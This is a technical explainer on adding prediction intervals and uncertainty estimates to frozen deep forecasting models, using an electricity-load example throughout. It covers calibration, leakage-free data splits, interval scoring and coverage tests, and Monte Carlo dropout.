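# Adding uncertainty estimates to deep forecasting models whose architecture is fixed

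## Forecast errors, prediction intervals and what a fixed architecture allows

Time series forecasting predicts a quantity's future values from its past ones, often using related variables such as temperature or the day of the week. Grid operators use it to forecast electricity load, and hospitals use it to forecast admissions. A deep forecaster is a neural network with many layers that takes in a window of recent history and returns one number for each future time step up to its horizon, which is how many steps ahead it forecasts. *The Forecast After the Forecast* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the input as a table of L past time steps by d variables, and the output as a table of H future steps by m target series. For example, a load forecaster with L = 168 and H = 24 takes in a week of hourly data and forecasts each hour of the next day.

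Each of those 24 numbers is a point forecast, a single predicted value for one future time step. A control room that receives "500 MW" for six o'clock tomorrow evening can't use that number alone to decide how much spare generation to keep on standby. A probabilistic forecast describes the range of possible outcomes and how likely they are. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three forms: quantiles (values that the outcome should stay below with a stated probability), the parameters of a distribution at each time step, and sets of simulated future paths. The paper surveys foundation models, which are forecasters pretrained on many series and applied to new ones without training on them. Two-thirds of the surveyed models return only point forecasts or distribution parameters.

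### Why a network trained on squared error gives no interval

Training adjusts the network's weights until some measure of error on past data is as small as possible. The usual measure is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. For an input x, an outcome Y and a forecast c, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-c)^2 \mid x] = \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x) + (\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x]-c)^2$$

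Only the second part depends on c, so training pulls the forecast towards the mean of the possible outcomes, and the variance doesn't affect it. Suppose the load is equally likely to be 480 or 520 MW on one kind of evening, and 400 or 600 MW on another. The best forecast is 500 MW for both, so the output doesn't distinguish them. Training on absolute error leads to the median instead of the mean, as Perez-Diaz and colleagues point out, but the forecast still doesn't show how widely the outcomes vary.

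The missing spread can be estimated from the residuals, which are the observed values minus the forecasts. The oldest method for building an interval multiplies the standard deviation of past residuals by a factor k, then adds the result to the forecast and subtracts it from the forecast to get the two limits. If the errors follow a normal distribution, k is 1.64 for a 90% interval and 1.96 for a 95% interval, according to the textbook section *Prediction intervals*. The method takes almost no computation, but it gives every hour's interval the same width. Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Point Forecasts*, a survey of probabilistic methods, that it assumes independent errors with constant variance. Temporal data often violate that assumption, and the intervals can then be badly wrong, especially several steps ahead.

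The developer must also choose which residuals to use. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, warned that intervals tend to be too narrow because models forecast new data less well than their fit to old data suggests. The warning applies even more to large networks, which can fit their training data very closely. Most methods that use residuals therefore need a calibration set, a group of past cases held out from training to measure the forecaster's errors.

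A developer who is free to alter the network can avoid much of this by changing what it returns, which a fixed architecture does not allow. *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection* (2026) gives an example with three neural forecasters, DLinear, PatchTST and TimesNet. The researchers first trained all three on squared error. For one of their interval methods, they then replaced the single output with a lower and an upper quantile and trained separate models with a different loss for the 95% level.

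### Coverage and calibration

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability, such as 90%. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. Hyndman writes in *Forecasting in R* that 80% intervals should contain 80% of future observations. A forecaster that issues a 90% interval for every hour of a year issues 8,760 intervals, and about 876 outcomes should fall outside them. Far fewer misses would mean that the intervals are wider than they need to be.

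A forecasting model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, at 50% and 80% as well as at 90%. In practice, models are often miscalibrated, usually with intervals that are too narrow, which is dangerous because they understate the uncertainty. In a comparison on electricity prices, *Analyzing Uncertainty Quantification in Statistical and Deep Learning Models* (2025), the naive baseline models' intervals covered more outcomes than they should have. All the other models, including neural networks already equipped with uncertainty methods, tended to produce intervals that were too narrow.

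Prediction intervals can have good coverage on average but poor coverage where it matters. Marginal coverage is the average over all cases, and conditional coverage is the coverage within one kind of case, such as volatile periods. Intervals that contain 94% of outcomes in the calm five-sixths of hours and 70% in the volatile sixth have a marginal coverage of 90%, but an operator who relies on that figure will underestimate the uncertainty in the volatile hours. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a marketplace's production system, where the intervals were least reliable for the customers whose demand was hardest to forecast. The study also used the same procedure to build intervals for twenty-five forecasting methods. The method with the best point forecasts ranked eleventh on interval quality, so point accuracy is a weak guide to the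 quality of a model's intervals.

### Noise and model uncertainty

A forecast can miss for two different reasons. Noise uncertainty, which the literature also calls aleatoric, is the spread in the outcome that remains even if the model is perfect given its inputs. People switch on ovens at slightly different times every evening, and no history of the load will reveal when. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is doubt about the model's weights or form, which more data could reduce. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, give the standard way to combine them. If θ stands for the weights, and several settings of the weights are plausible given the training data, then

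$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x,\theta)] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x,\theta])$$

The first term is the noise variance averaged over the plausible settings. The second is the variance among the forecasts those settings would produce.

Suppose an hourly load forecaster predicts 500 MW, with a standard deviation of 6 MW from model uncertainty and 20 MW from noise. If the two sources are independent, their variances add, and the total standard deviation is √(6² + 20²), or about 20.9 MW. If the errors are also normally distributed, a 90% interval extends 1.64 standard deviations either side of the prediction, which gives 500 ± 34 MW.

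The smaller source adds little to the total. An interval based on the noise alone would be ± 33 MW and would still cover between 88% and 89% of outcomes, while one based on the model uncertainty alone would be ± 10 MW and would cover about 36%. This matters in practice because several of the best-known methods, including Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles, measure how far different versions of a network disagree. When the network returns only a point forecast, these methods give the 6 MW of model uncertainty, and the user has to estimate the 20 MW of noise separately. People confuse prediction intervals with confidence intervals in the same way. *Statistical vs. Deep Learning Models for Estimating Substance Overdose Excess Mortality* (2025) explains that a prediction interval has to account for the variability of individual outcomes as well as for uncertainty about the parameters.

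Model uncertainty matters most on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a heatwave pushes the temperature above anything in the training data and model uncertainty rises from 6 to 30 MW. Total uncertainty becomes about 36 MW, and the 90% interval widens to ± 59 MW. An interval based only on the noise estimated from ordinary evenings would still be ± 33 MW.

Noise and model uncertainty are harder to separate in a real network than in the example. Jiménez and colleagues show that systematic error in the forecasts ends up in the noise estimate. If the load forecaster always came out 10 MW too low, a noise model fitted around its forecasts would settle near √(20² + 10²), or 22.4 MW, even though better training could remove the excess over 20 MW. In their test on synthetic data, an ensemble gave a high noise estimate and a low model uncertainty where the true curve was hard to learn and the noise was close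 to zero, roughly the reverse of the truth. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) cites several studies in which the two estimates correlate so strongly that it is doubtful whether they measure different things. This matters more for deciding whether to collect more data than for producing intervals, because coverage depends on the total uncertainty and residuals from a calibration set already contain both sources.

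### Three meanings of "fixed architecture"

People who say they cannot change a model's architecture may have any one of three access levels, which differ in what the user can do with the model.

Sometimes the layers must stay as they are, but the user has the code and data and can retrain the weights. This happens when other software depends on the exact shape of the inputs and outputs, or when a team has spent months tuning a design and does not want to change it. The choice of uncertainty method is then limited by the compute needed for each training run.

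**Weights readable.** The user can inspect the weights and the hidden values (the intermediate numbers that each layer passes to the next), but the model is frozen, meaning that its weights can no longer be changed. One reason is the cost of retraining. Liang and colleagues add that full retraining or architectural changes can destabilise a system that operators have hardened for production. A regulator or an internal validation team may also have approved one particular set of weights, so a retrained copy would need approval again. Sometimes the training data no longer exist, or never belonged to the user, as with a pretrained model downloaded from its developer.

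With forecast-only access, the user sends inputs and receives numbers, through a supplier's commercial interface or from a compiled file. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), which also sorts language-model methods by access, gives security and proprietary reasons for hiding everything except the outputs. Bramlage and Curio (2025), in *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks*, say that real projects frequently lack either the budget for retraining or the access to parameters and hidden values that other methods require. A buyer should first check what the interface offers, since some return more than point forecasts. Nixtla, for example, documents quantiles, intervals and simulated paths for its TimeGPT service.

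Each method below appears beside the most restrictive access level at which it normally works. It remains available to anyone with more access.

| Access level | Method | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining allowed | Bayesian neural network | Learns a distribution for the weights in place of single values |
| Retraining allowed | Ensemble | Trains several copies of the same layers and compares their forecasts |
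| Retraining allowed | Monte Carlo dropout | Trains with random units switched off, and keeps switching them off when forecasting |
| Weights readable | Laplace approximation | Puts a normal distribution around the trained weights |
| Weights readable | Gaussian-process activations | Attaches a variance to hidden values that grows away from the training data |
| Weights readable | Feature-based intervals | Predicts the size of the errors from the network's own hidden values |
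| Forecasts only | Second model of the errors | Learns the size of the errors from inputs and forecasts |
| Forecasts only | Conformal prediction | Sets the width from ranked errors on the calibration set |
| Forecasts only | Altered inputs | Changes the input slightly and measures how far the forecast moves |

Methods do not always divide cleanly into those that can be added after training and those that cannot. Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, class Monte Carlo dropout as a method that cannot be added after training, but Bramlage and Curio mention work that injects dropout into finished networks. If the developer trained the forecaster with dropout, the user only has to leave it switched on during prediction, without changing the weights.

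Readable weights are also less useful without data. The method of Bergna and colleagues starts by running the training inputs through the frozen network and storing the hidden values. It does not need the outcomes, but a team that has lost its training set would have to find representative inputs elsewhere. Some methods also change the point forecast. Bergna and colleagues designed theirs to leave it unchanged, and they note that Monte Carlo dropout and Laplace approximations do not guarantee this. If an auditor has approved the 500 MW forecast, a method that returns 503 MW may be unusable however good its intervals are.

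### Four costs

Access to the model determines which methods are possible. The choice among them depends largely on how much extra training, memory and held-out data each one requires, and how many extra passes through the network it needs per forecast.

The most visible burden of adding uncertainty estimates is extra training. An ensemble of five means training five networks. Training a second model of the forecast errors usually takes much less computation. Bramlage and Curio fitted theirs in between a few minutes and about two hours on one high-end graphics processor.

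A pass is one run of the network from input to output. An ordinary point forecast needs one pass, while methods that sample need more. For example, *Think Before You Forecast* (2026) generates several candidate forecasts from a frozen model and uses their spread for intervals, so the computation grows with the number of candidates. Fifty passes of 10 milliseconds each take half a second, which is acceptable for an hourly load forecast, but the same fiftyfold increase matters to a retailer that updates forecasts for a million products overnight.

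Memory use follows a different pattern. The five-member ensemble has to store five sets of weights. The activation method of Bergna and colleagues needs only one pass per forecast, but it has to store a compressed set of hidden values alongside the network.

Held-out data are the requirement that people most often overlook. A calibration set of 1,000 hours takes about six weeks out of the load record, typically the most recent six weeks, which are also the most useful for training. A monthly series contains only 120 observations in ten years. If the developer trained a frozen model on the whole record, no data are left to hold out, and the user has to wait for new observations.

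## Setting aside data and scoring the intervals

Before choosing an interval method, the user has to decide which past data to use for training the forecaster, setting the interval widths, and testing the intervals. A mistake in this split makes every later result look better than it is, whichever method the user chooses.

### Splitting the record in time order

The standard division uses three consecutive periods. The developer fits the weights on the training period, and the user then computes residuals on the calibration period and measures the intervals' coverage on the test period. For example, if the load record covers three years and the developer trained the forecaster on the first two, the user could calibrate on January to June of the third year and test on July to December. The order matters because, in operation, the intervals always apply to data later than the data used to set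 their width.

A forecast issued at noon on 30 June for the next 24 hours has half its outcomes in July. The simplest rule is to keep only the forecasts whose outcomes all fall inside one period. Their input windows can include data from the previous period, since an operator would also have that data when issuing the forecast.

A single split tests the intervals on only one part of the year. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) contrasts fixed-origin and rolling-origin evaluation. In a fixed-origin evaluation, all forecasts start from one date, so a single series yields only one forecast per step of the horizon, and a holiday week can distort the result. In a rolling-origin evaluation, the starting date moves forward repeatedly. The user of the load forecaster could calibrate on January to March and test on April, then repeat this one month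 later each time through December, which gives nine test months. As each new month is added to the calibration period, the oldest can be dropped to keep the length constant, or the period can grow.

With a frozen model, only the inputs change from one starting date to the next. If the developer will retrain the model every month in operation, they should also retrain it monthly during the evaluation, because an outdated model usually has larger residuals. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, 2026) stores the residuals in a table with one row per starting date and one column per horizon. This keeps the small errors of hour-ahead forecasts separate from the larger errors of day-ahead forecasts.

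### How held-out data leak into training

Leakage happens when information from the held-out data reaches the model during training. It makes the residuals too small, so the intervals built from them are too narrow.

Random splitting is a common cause of leakage because neighbouring input windows are almost identical. Two windows of length L that start s steps apart share (L − s)/L of their values, which is 99.4% for week-long windows one hour apart. A random split therefore puts near-copies of most test windows into the training set. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) measured the effect in sensor data. When the researchers increased the step between windows from 2 to 100 samples, precision under a random split fell by a median of 0.256, although some of that fall came from having less training data.

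*Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (Albelali and Ahmed, 2025) tested a small recurrent network on 1,462 days of temperatures, comparing windows cut before the data were split with windows cut afterwards. In ten-fold cross-validation, where each tenth of the record serves once as test data, cutting the windows first lowered the measured error by up to 20.5%. When the record was instead split in time order at one or two points, the effect was typically below 5%, probably because fewer windows straddle a boundary. If the load forecaster's residuals came out 20.5% too small, its 90% interval would shrink from ± 34 to ± 27 MW and cover only about 81% of outcomes.

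Hewamalage and colleagues describe less obvious ways that future information can leak into forecasts, such as normalising or smoothing the whole series before splitting it, or using a daily average before the day is over. Testing a load forecaster with measured temperatures also leaks future information if the forecaster will have only weather forecasts in operation.

Early stopping can leak information too. Developers often stop training when the error on held-out data stops falling. If they use the calibration set for this, they select the version of the network with the smallest residuals on those hours, and those residuals are small partly by chance. Tuning the learning rate on the calibration set causes the same problem, as does using the test period to choose among interval methods. Early stopping needs its own validation period, cut from the end of the training data. Anyone who receives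 a frozen model needs to know which dates the developer used for training and tuning and, for a foundation model, what data it was pretrained on.

According to Hewamalage and colleagues, random cross-validation is valid for models that forecast only from a fixed window of the series' own past values, provided that the residuals are uncorrelated over time. It also makes good use of short series. It is harder to justify when the aim is to calibrate intervals for a future that may differ from the past. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested 14 models, using a fifth of the forecasts to learn a correction to each model's quantiles. The correction cut the pooled calibration error by 67% when the researchers drew that fifth at random, but by 37% when they took the earliest fifth, as a real user would have to.

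### Measures for intervals and distributions

For n intervals with lower limits l, upper limits u and outcomes y, coverage and mean width are

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{l_i \le y_i \le u_i\}, \qquad \text{width} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (u_i - l_i)$$

where the symbol **1** equals one if the condition in braces holds and zero otherwise. Enormous intervals would have perfect coverage, so the two figures only make sense together. The Winkler interval score combines them. For an interval with stated coverage 1 − α, it is the width plus a penalty for any miss:

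$$W = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

A lower score is better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each megawatt by which the outcome misses the interval adds 20 to the score. If the interval runs from 465 to 535 MW and the load is 545 MW, the score is 70 + 20 × 10 = 270. If the load were 530 MW, the score would be 70, the width of the interval.

Averaged over many hours, the score penalises intervals that are too narrow or too wide. With the load forecaster's normally distributed errors, the average score is about 86 for the correct interval of ± 34 MW, 192 for ± 10 MW, and 120 for ± 60 MW.

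Pinball loss scores a single quantile. For a quantile forecast q at level τ, Chung, Char and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Pinball Loss*, write it as

$$\rho_\tau(y,q) = (q-y)\,(\mathbf{1}\{y \le q\} - \tau)$$

At the 95% level, an outcome 10 MW above the quantile gives a loss of 9.5, and an outcome 10 MW below it gives a loss of 0.5. Training on this loss therefore pushes the forecast up until only about one outcome in twenty exceeds it. The Winkler score is 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses at the interval's two limits. In the example above, those losses are 4 and 9.5, so the score is again 20 × 13.5 = 270.

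The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends this to a whole distribution. If F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int \big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\,dz = 2\int_0^1 \rho_\tau\big(y,F^{-1}(\tau)\big)\,d\tau$$

The second form is twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels, so a handful of quantiles can approximate it. The CRPS of a point forecast is its absolute error, so point and probabilistic forecasts can be compared directly. When the load is 545 MW, a forecast of exactly 500 MW scores 45, and a normal distribution around 500 MW with a standard deviation of 20.9 MW scores about 33.

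All these scores are in the units of the data, so the series with the largest values dominate an average over many series. Researchers therefore often divide the Winkler score by the error of a naive forecast. The weighted quantile loss is a sum of pinball losses divided by the sum of the absolute outcomes.

The probability integral transform, or PIT, checks calibration alone. It is F(y), the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than the one that occurred. In the example, it is 0.98 for 545 MW. If a continuous forecast distribution is calibrated, the PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A histogram with peaks at both ends means the distributions are too narrow, a hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means the forecasts are biased. The PIT needs a full distribution, so it can't be used with a method that returns only one interval.

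### Why a good average score can hide poor calibration

With unlimited data, the true quantiles have the lowest expected pinball loss. With limited data and imperfect models, a lower loss doesn't guarantee better calibration. Chung and colleagues prove that for any quantile model that is perfectly calibrated on average on a finite dataset, some other model has a lower pinball loss at every level but worse calibration. In an extreme case, a model that set all its quantiles equal to the eventual outcome would have zero pinball loss, yet every outcome would lie at or below its 10% quantile, when only a tenth should.

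No forecaster can do that on new data, but a flexible network can come close on its training data. In a synthetic experiment by Chung and colleagues, the pinball loss on test data kept falling while calibration on the same data got worse. The network's predicted spread ended up narrower than the spread of the true noise.

Scores also combine calibration with the accuracy of the point forecast, so a badly calibrated model can score better than a well-calibrated one. The load forecaster with intervals of ± 60 MW covers 99.6% of outcomes instead of the intended 90%, and its Winkler score averages about 120. A less accurate model with correct 90% intervals, whose errors have a standard deviation of 30 MW, would average about 124, which is worse because lower Winkler scores are better.

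Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found the same thing in glucose readings from 16 people. They measured calibration separately with the probabilistic calibration error, which compares each quantile level with the share of outcomes at or below that quantile:

$$\mathrm{PCE} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{\tau \in Q}\left|\,\tau - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{y_i \le \hat q_{i,\tau}\}\right|$$

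Here Q is the set of levels from 10% to 90% in steps of ten. ARIMA, a classical statistical model, had the best weighted quantile loss at 56.26, slightly better than the foundation model TiRex at 56.56. But ARIMA's calibration error was 0.141, against 0.031 for TiRex. Its intervals were about twice as wide as TiRex's and contained on average 28 percentage points more outcomes than their stated coverage. On daily crime counts, the neural network N-BEATS had the best quantile loss, but its calibration error of 0.103 was about three times that of the worst-calibrated foundation model.

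Intervals that are calibrated on average can still be too wide to be useful. A sensible approach is to require calibration first and then prefer the narrowest intervals, which Chung and colleagues take from earlier work on probabilistic forecasting.

### How precisely a test measures coverage

Measured coverage is a sample proportion, so it has sampling error. With n independent outcomes and true coverage p, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 500 hours at 90% coverage, this is 1.3 percentage points, so measured coverage between about 87% and 93% is compatible with correct intervals.

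Hourly misses are rarely independent, because a cold front or a public holiday can push the forecast off for hours at a time. If the misses follow a first-order process, in which each hour depends only on the one before, and the correlation between neighbouring hours is ρ, the effective sample size is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.8, the 500 hours are worth about 56 independent ones and the standard error rises to 4 points, so a measured coverage of 83% would not be strong evidence against the intervals. A correlation of 0.8 is severe, since the chance of a miss is 82% after a miss and 2% after a hit. To bring the standard error back to 1.3 points, the user would need 4,500 hours, or about six months.

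Issuing more forecasts over the same period does little to make the coverage estimate more precise. A model that makes a 24-hour forecast every hour for 500 hours produces 12,000 intervals, but most outcomes appear in 24 of them. The glucose comparison by Adler and colleagues used 13,840 forecasts, all from the same 16 people. A safer way to estimate the error in coverage is to resample whole blocks, such as weeks or entire series, and see how much the coverage varies.

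The calibration set adds its own sampling error, because a different six weeks would have produced a slightly different width. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) bounds the gap between measured and stated coverage by the sum of two terms, one for the calibration data and one for the test data. With 500 independent hours in each set, the combined standard error is about 1.9 percentage points.

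### Coverage within groups, and clustered misses

An overall figure can hide large errors that cancel out. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* reports that Moirai-Small's pooled calibration error on hourly traffic speeds was only 0.008, but its coverage varied with the time of day, with errors of up to 38 percentage points at individual horizons. The user should report coverage separately for each horizon, each series and each level of volatility. Volatility has to be measured from information available when the forecast is made, such as the spread of the load over the previous day. Grouping forecasts by the outcome itself would make even perfect intervals look bad, because extreme outcomes are the most likely to fall outside them.

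Small groups give noisy results. If 500 independent hours are divided into five equal groups, each group's coverage has a standard error of 3 points, so one group may look poor by chance. In the same study, for datasets with fewer than 50 forecast windows, estimation noise made up about two-thirds of the extra error that appeared after grouping by predicted value. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes training a predictive model, instead of using fixed groups, to find where coverage departs from its target.

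Two tests from financial risk management formalise these checks. The Kupiec test asks whether the overall miss rate is right. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the statistic for T₁ misses and T₀ hits, where p is the intended miss rate and π = T₁/(T₀ + T₁) is the observed one:

$$LR_{uc} = -2\ln\frac{(1-p)^{T_0}\,p^{T_1}}{(1-\pi)^{T_0}\,\pi^{T_1}}$$

If the intervals are correct, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. For 65 misses in 500 hours at the 90% level, the statistic is 4.6, so the test rejects the intervals. However, the test assumes that misses are independent. With the autocorrelation above, a miss rate of 13% is less than one standard error from the intended 10%, so the rejection would be unjustified.

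Christoffersen's independence test checks whether a miss makes another miss more likely. It compares the miss rate after a hit with the miss rate after a miss, again using a likelihood ratio with a 5% threshold of 3.84. Suppose 50 of the 500 hours are misses, and 30 of those come directly after another miss. The Kupiec statistic is zero because coverage is exactly 90%, but the miss rate is 4% after a hit and 60% after a miss, which gives an independence statistic of about 94. These intervals have the right average width but do not widen when the load becomes hard to forecast. Adding the two statistics gives a joint test with a threshold of 5.99.

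*Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (2026) used six different models to set constant loss thresholds for a stock-market fund. On later data, all six failed the independence test at the 5% level, because large losses cluster in volatile periods.

Overlapping forecasts made many steps ahead, such as 24 hours, have correlated errors even for an ideal model, because the same unexpected event affects many of them. Testing each hour of the day separately avoids this, because the forecasts are then 24 hours apart.

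*Volatility in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out another problem with pooling many series. If some series have higher miss rates than others, the pooled test wrongly registers that difference as clustering. The study instead counts consecutive misses within each series and compares the count with the number expected if the same misses fell at random. The 50 misses above include 30 consecutive pairs, whereas chance alone would produce about five.

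## Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout runs one trained network many times on the same input, switching off a random selection of its units on each pass. The spread of the resulting forecasts is an estimate of model uncertainty. The method is popular because it needs only one trained network and a few extra lines of code, but intervals based on this spread alone are far too narrow.

### Dropout in training

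Dropout began as a way to stop a network from fitting accidental details of its training data. During training, each unit in a layer outputs zero with probability r, the dropout rate. The software draws a new pattern of zeros, called a mask, for every training example, so no unit can depend on another always being active. Most software also divides the surviving values by 1 − r to keep the layer's average output the same. At a rate of 10%, a unit with the value 9 becomes 0 one time in ten and 10 the other nine times.

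In ordinary prediction, the software turns dropout off and uses every unit, so the same input always gives the same forecast. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. The user runs the same input through the network T times, with a new mask each time, and takes the mean of the T forecasts as the point forecast. The variance of the outcome is then approximately

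$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat y_t-\bar y)^2 + \frac{1}{\tau}$$

where ŷ with subscript t is the forecast from pass t, ȳ is the mean forecast, and τ is the noise precision, which is one divided by the noise variance.

Suppose five passes of the load forecaster give 491, 497, 500, 503 and 509 MW. Their mean is 500 and their variance is 36, which corresponds to the 6 MW of model uncertainty. Adding the noise variance of 400 gives a total of 436 and the same interval of ± 34 MW as before. The variance of the passes doesn't include the noise, because each pass estimates only the average load under one version of the network.

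### The Bayesian argument

In Bayesian statistics, the posterior is the probability distribution over a model's weights after seeing the training data. An ideal forecast would average over all possible weights in proportion to their posterior probability, but nobody can calculate this exactly for a large network. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q and adjusts q to bring it as close to the posterior as possible. If ω stands for the weights, and X and Y for the training inputs and outcomes, this means minimising

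$$-\int q(\omega)\log p(Y \mid X,\omega)\,d\omega + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big)$$

The first term is small when weights drawn from q fit the data well. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much q differs from the prior p(ω), the distribution assumed before seeing any data.

Gal and Ghahramani chose a q that corresponds to dropout. Sampling from q means setting randomly chosen columns of a fitted weight matrix to zero, with probabilities that the user fixes in advance. Estimating the first term with one random mask per training example turns it into the squared error of a network training with dropout. The second term becomes approximately a penalty on the squared weights, called weight decay, which developers often use anyway. Ordinary dropout training therefore fits q, and every later pass with a new mask gives a forecast from one draw of the weights.

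The derivation also yields a formula for the noise precision:

$$\tau = \frac{p\,l^2}{2N\lambda}$$

Here p is the probability of keeping a unit (1 − r), N is the number of training examples, λ is the strength of the weight decay, and l is a length-scale the user chooses to express how smooth the function should be. Suppose the load forecaster was trained on two years of hourly data with a 10% dropout rate, l = 1 and λ = 0.000001, and one unit of its scaled output is 100 MW. The formula gives a precision of 25.7 and a noise standard deviation of 19.7 MW. Ten times the weight decay would raise the estimated standard deviation to 62 MW, although the load would be no noisier.

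Gal and Ghahramani chose the precision that gave the best likelihood on validation data, then used the formula to set the weight decay. On ten regression datasets, none of them a forecasting task, this gave a better test likelihood than two earlier Bayesian methods. The owner of a frozen forecaster can't change the weight decay, so the practical choice is to estimate the noise from held-out residuals.

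### One mask for the whole sequence

A recurrent network reads its input window one time step at a time and carries hidden values forward as its memory. If the software draws a new dropout mask at every step, the noise accumulates. At a 10% dropout rate, a given memory unit has about a one in 50 million chance of never being dropped during a 168-hour window. *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that this noise prevents the network from retaining long-term memory.

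Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, used one dropout mask for the entire sequence, including on the recurrent connections. In the Bayesian interpretation, each pass produces a forecast from one draw of the weights. Because a recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, the same units should be dropped at every hour of the window.

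The theory doesn't strictly require the same mask at every step. *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) shows that separate masks for each step also fit the variational framework if the prior and q are defined step by step. The stronger argument for a shared mask is practical, since it improved perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 15 points in language-modelling results cited in the paper. Anyone applying the method to a recurrent forecaster should check which kind of mask the software uses, because some standard recurrent layers apply dropout only between stacked layers and not to the memory connections.

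### Running the passes on a trained forecaster

Deep-learning libraries have a training mode, which turns dropout on, and an evaluation mode, which turns it off. Putting the whole network back into training mode is a common mistake, because it also affects batch normalisation layers, which rescale hidden values. In evaluation mode these layers use averages stored during training, but in training mode they use the statistics of the current batch and update the stored averages. The forecast for one evening would then depend on which other evenings were in the batch, and the model, which is meant to stay frozen, would change.

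The safe procedure is to put the whole network into evaluation mode and then switch on only the dropout layers. Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, did this with the 25 dropout layers of a network that predicts how a car bumper deforms. If running the same input twice gives identical forecasts, dropout is still off, or the network has no dropout layers with a rate above zero.

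Monte Carlo dropout often can't be used on an exported model. Tools that convert a network for deployment usually delete the dropout layers, because they have no effect on an ordinary forecast. The user then needs the original model.

The number of passes needed depends on how precisely the user needs to estimate the spread. For roughly normal forecasts, the relative standard error of the estimated standard deviation is about 1/√(2T), which is 22% for 10 passes, 10% for 50 and 4% for 300. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for their plots but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate. With 50 passes, the 6 MW in the load example would typically be off by 0.6 MW, which changes the total of 20.9 MW by less than 0.2 MW. The mean of 50 passes would also vary by about 0.85 MW from run to run. A user who has to keep an approved forecast of 500 MW can centre the interval on the ordinary forecast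 and take only the width from the passes. The passes are independent, so 50 copies of the input can go through the network as one batch.

### Why sources disagree on whether retraining is necessary

Zhu and Laptev (2017), in *Deep and Confident Prediction for Time Series at Uber*, describe Monte Carlo dropout as directly applicable to any existing neural network. Others class it with methods that need retraining. In the main text of *Feature Fitted Online Conformal Prediction for Deep Time Series Forecasting Model*, Huang and Qiu (2025) contrast it with methods that avoid retraining, but they include it in their appendix because it leaves the original model unchanged.

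The disagreement mostly reflects whether the developer had already trained the model with dropout. Gal and Ghahramani limited their claim to existing models "trained with dropout", which need no new training. Their variational argument doesn't cover a forecaster trained without it. If retraining is possible, the developer can insert dropout layers and train again, as *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) did. Chavare also retrained instead of adding dropout to an existing model. Dropout layers have no weights and don't change the size of any input or output, so many teams with a fixed design could accept them.

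The remaining option is to inject dropout into a finished network that never had it, which Loquercio and colleagues (2020) and Ledda and colleagues (2023) studied. A single layer shows why the result is hard to interpret. Suppose the output is the sum of contributions c from the units in the last hidden layer. Dropout on those units leaves the average forecast unchanged and adds a variance of

$$\frac{r}{1-r}\sum_k c_k^2$$

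When a network trains with dropout, the variance that dropout adds to its forecasts is part of the expected squared error, so training keeps that variance small by spreading the forecast across many units. Training without dropout does not penalize this variance. For example, two networks could both forecast 500 MW with dropout off, the first with 100 units that each contribute 5 MW, and the second with 55 units that each add 50 MW and 45 that each subtract 50 MW. At a 10% dropout rate, the standard deviation of the forecast is 17 MW for the first network and 167 MW for the second.

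To get the correct 6 MW, the user would need a dropout rate of about 1.4% in the first network and 0.014% in the second, so the injected rate has to be chosen using held-out data. In a deeper network, injecting dropout can also shift the average forecast, because later layers transform the disturbed values nonlinearly. The user should compare the mean of the passes with the ordinary forecast before trusting the spread. The same caution applies when raising a network's dropout rate above the one used in training.

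### Intervals that leave out the noise

The most damaging mistake is to treat the spread of the passes as the total uncertainty. For the load forecaster, the passes alone give an interval of 500 ± 9.9 MW, which covers about 36% of outcomes instead of the intended 90%. Running more passes doesn't fix this, because it only makes the estimate of the 6 MW spread more precise.

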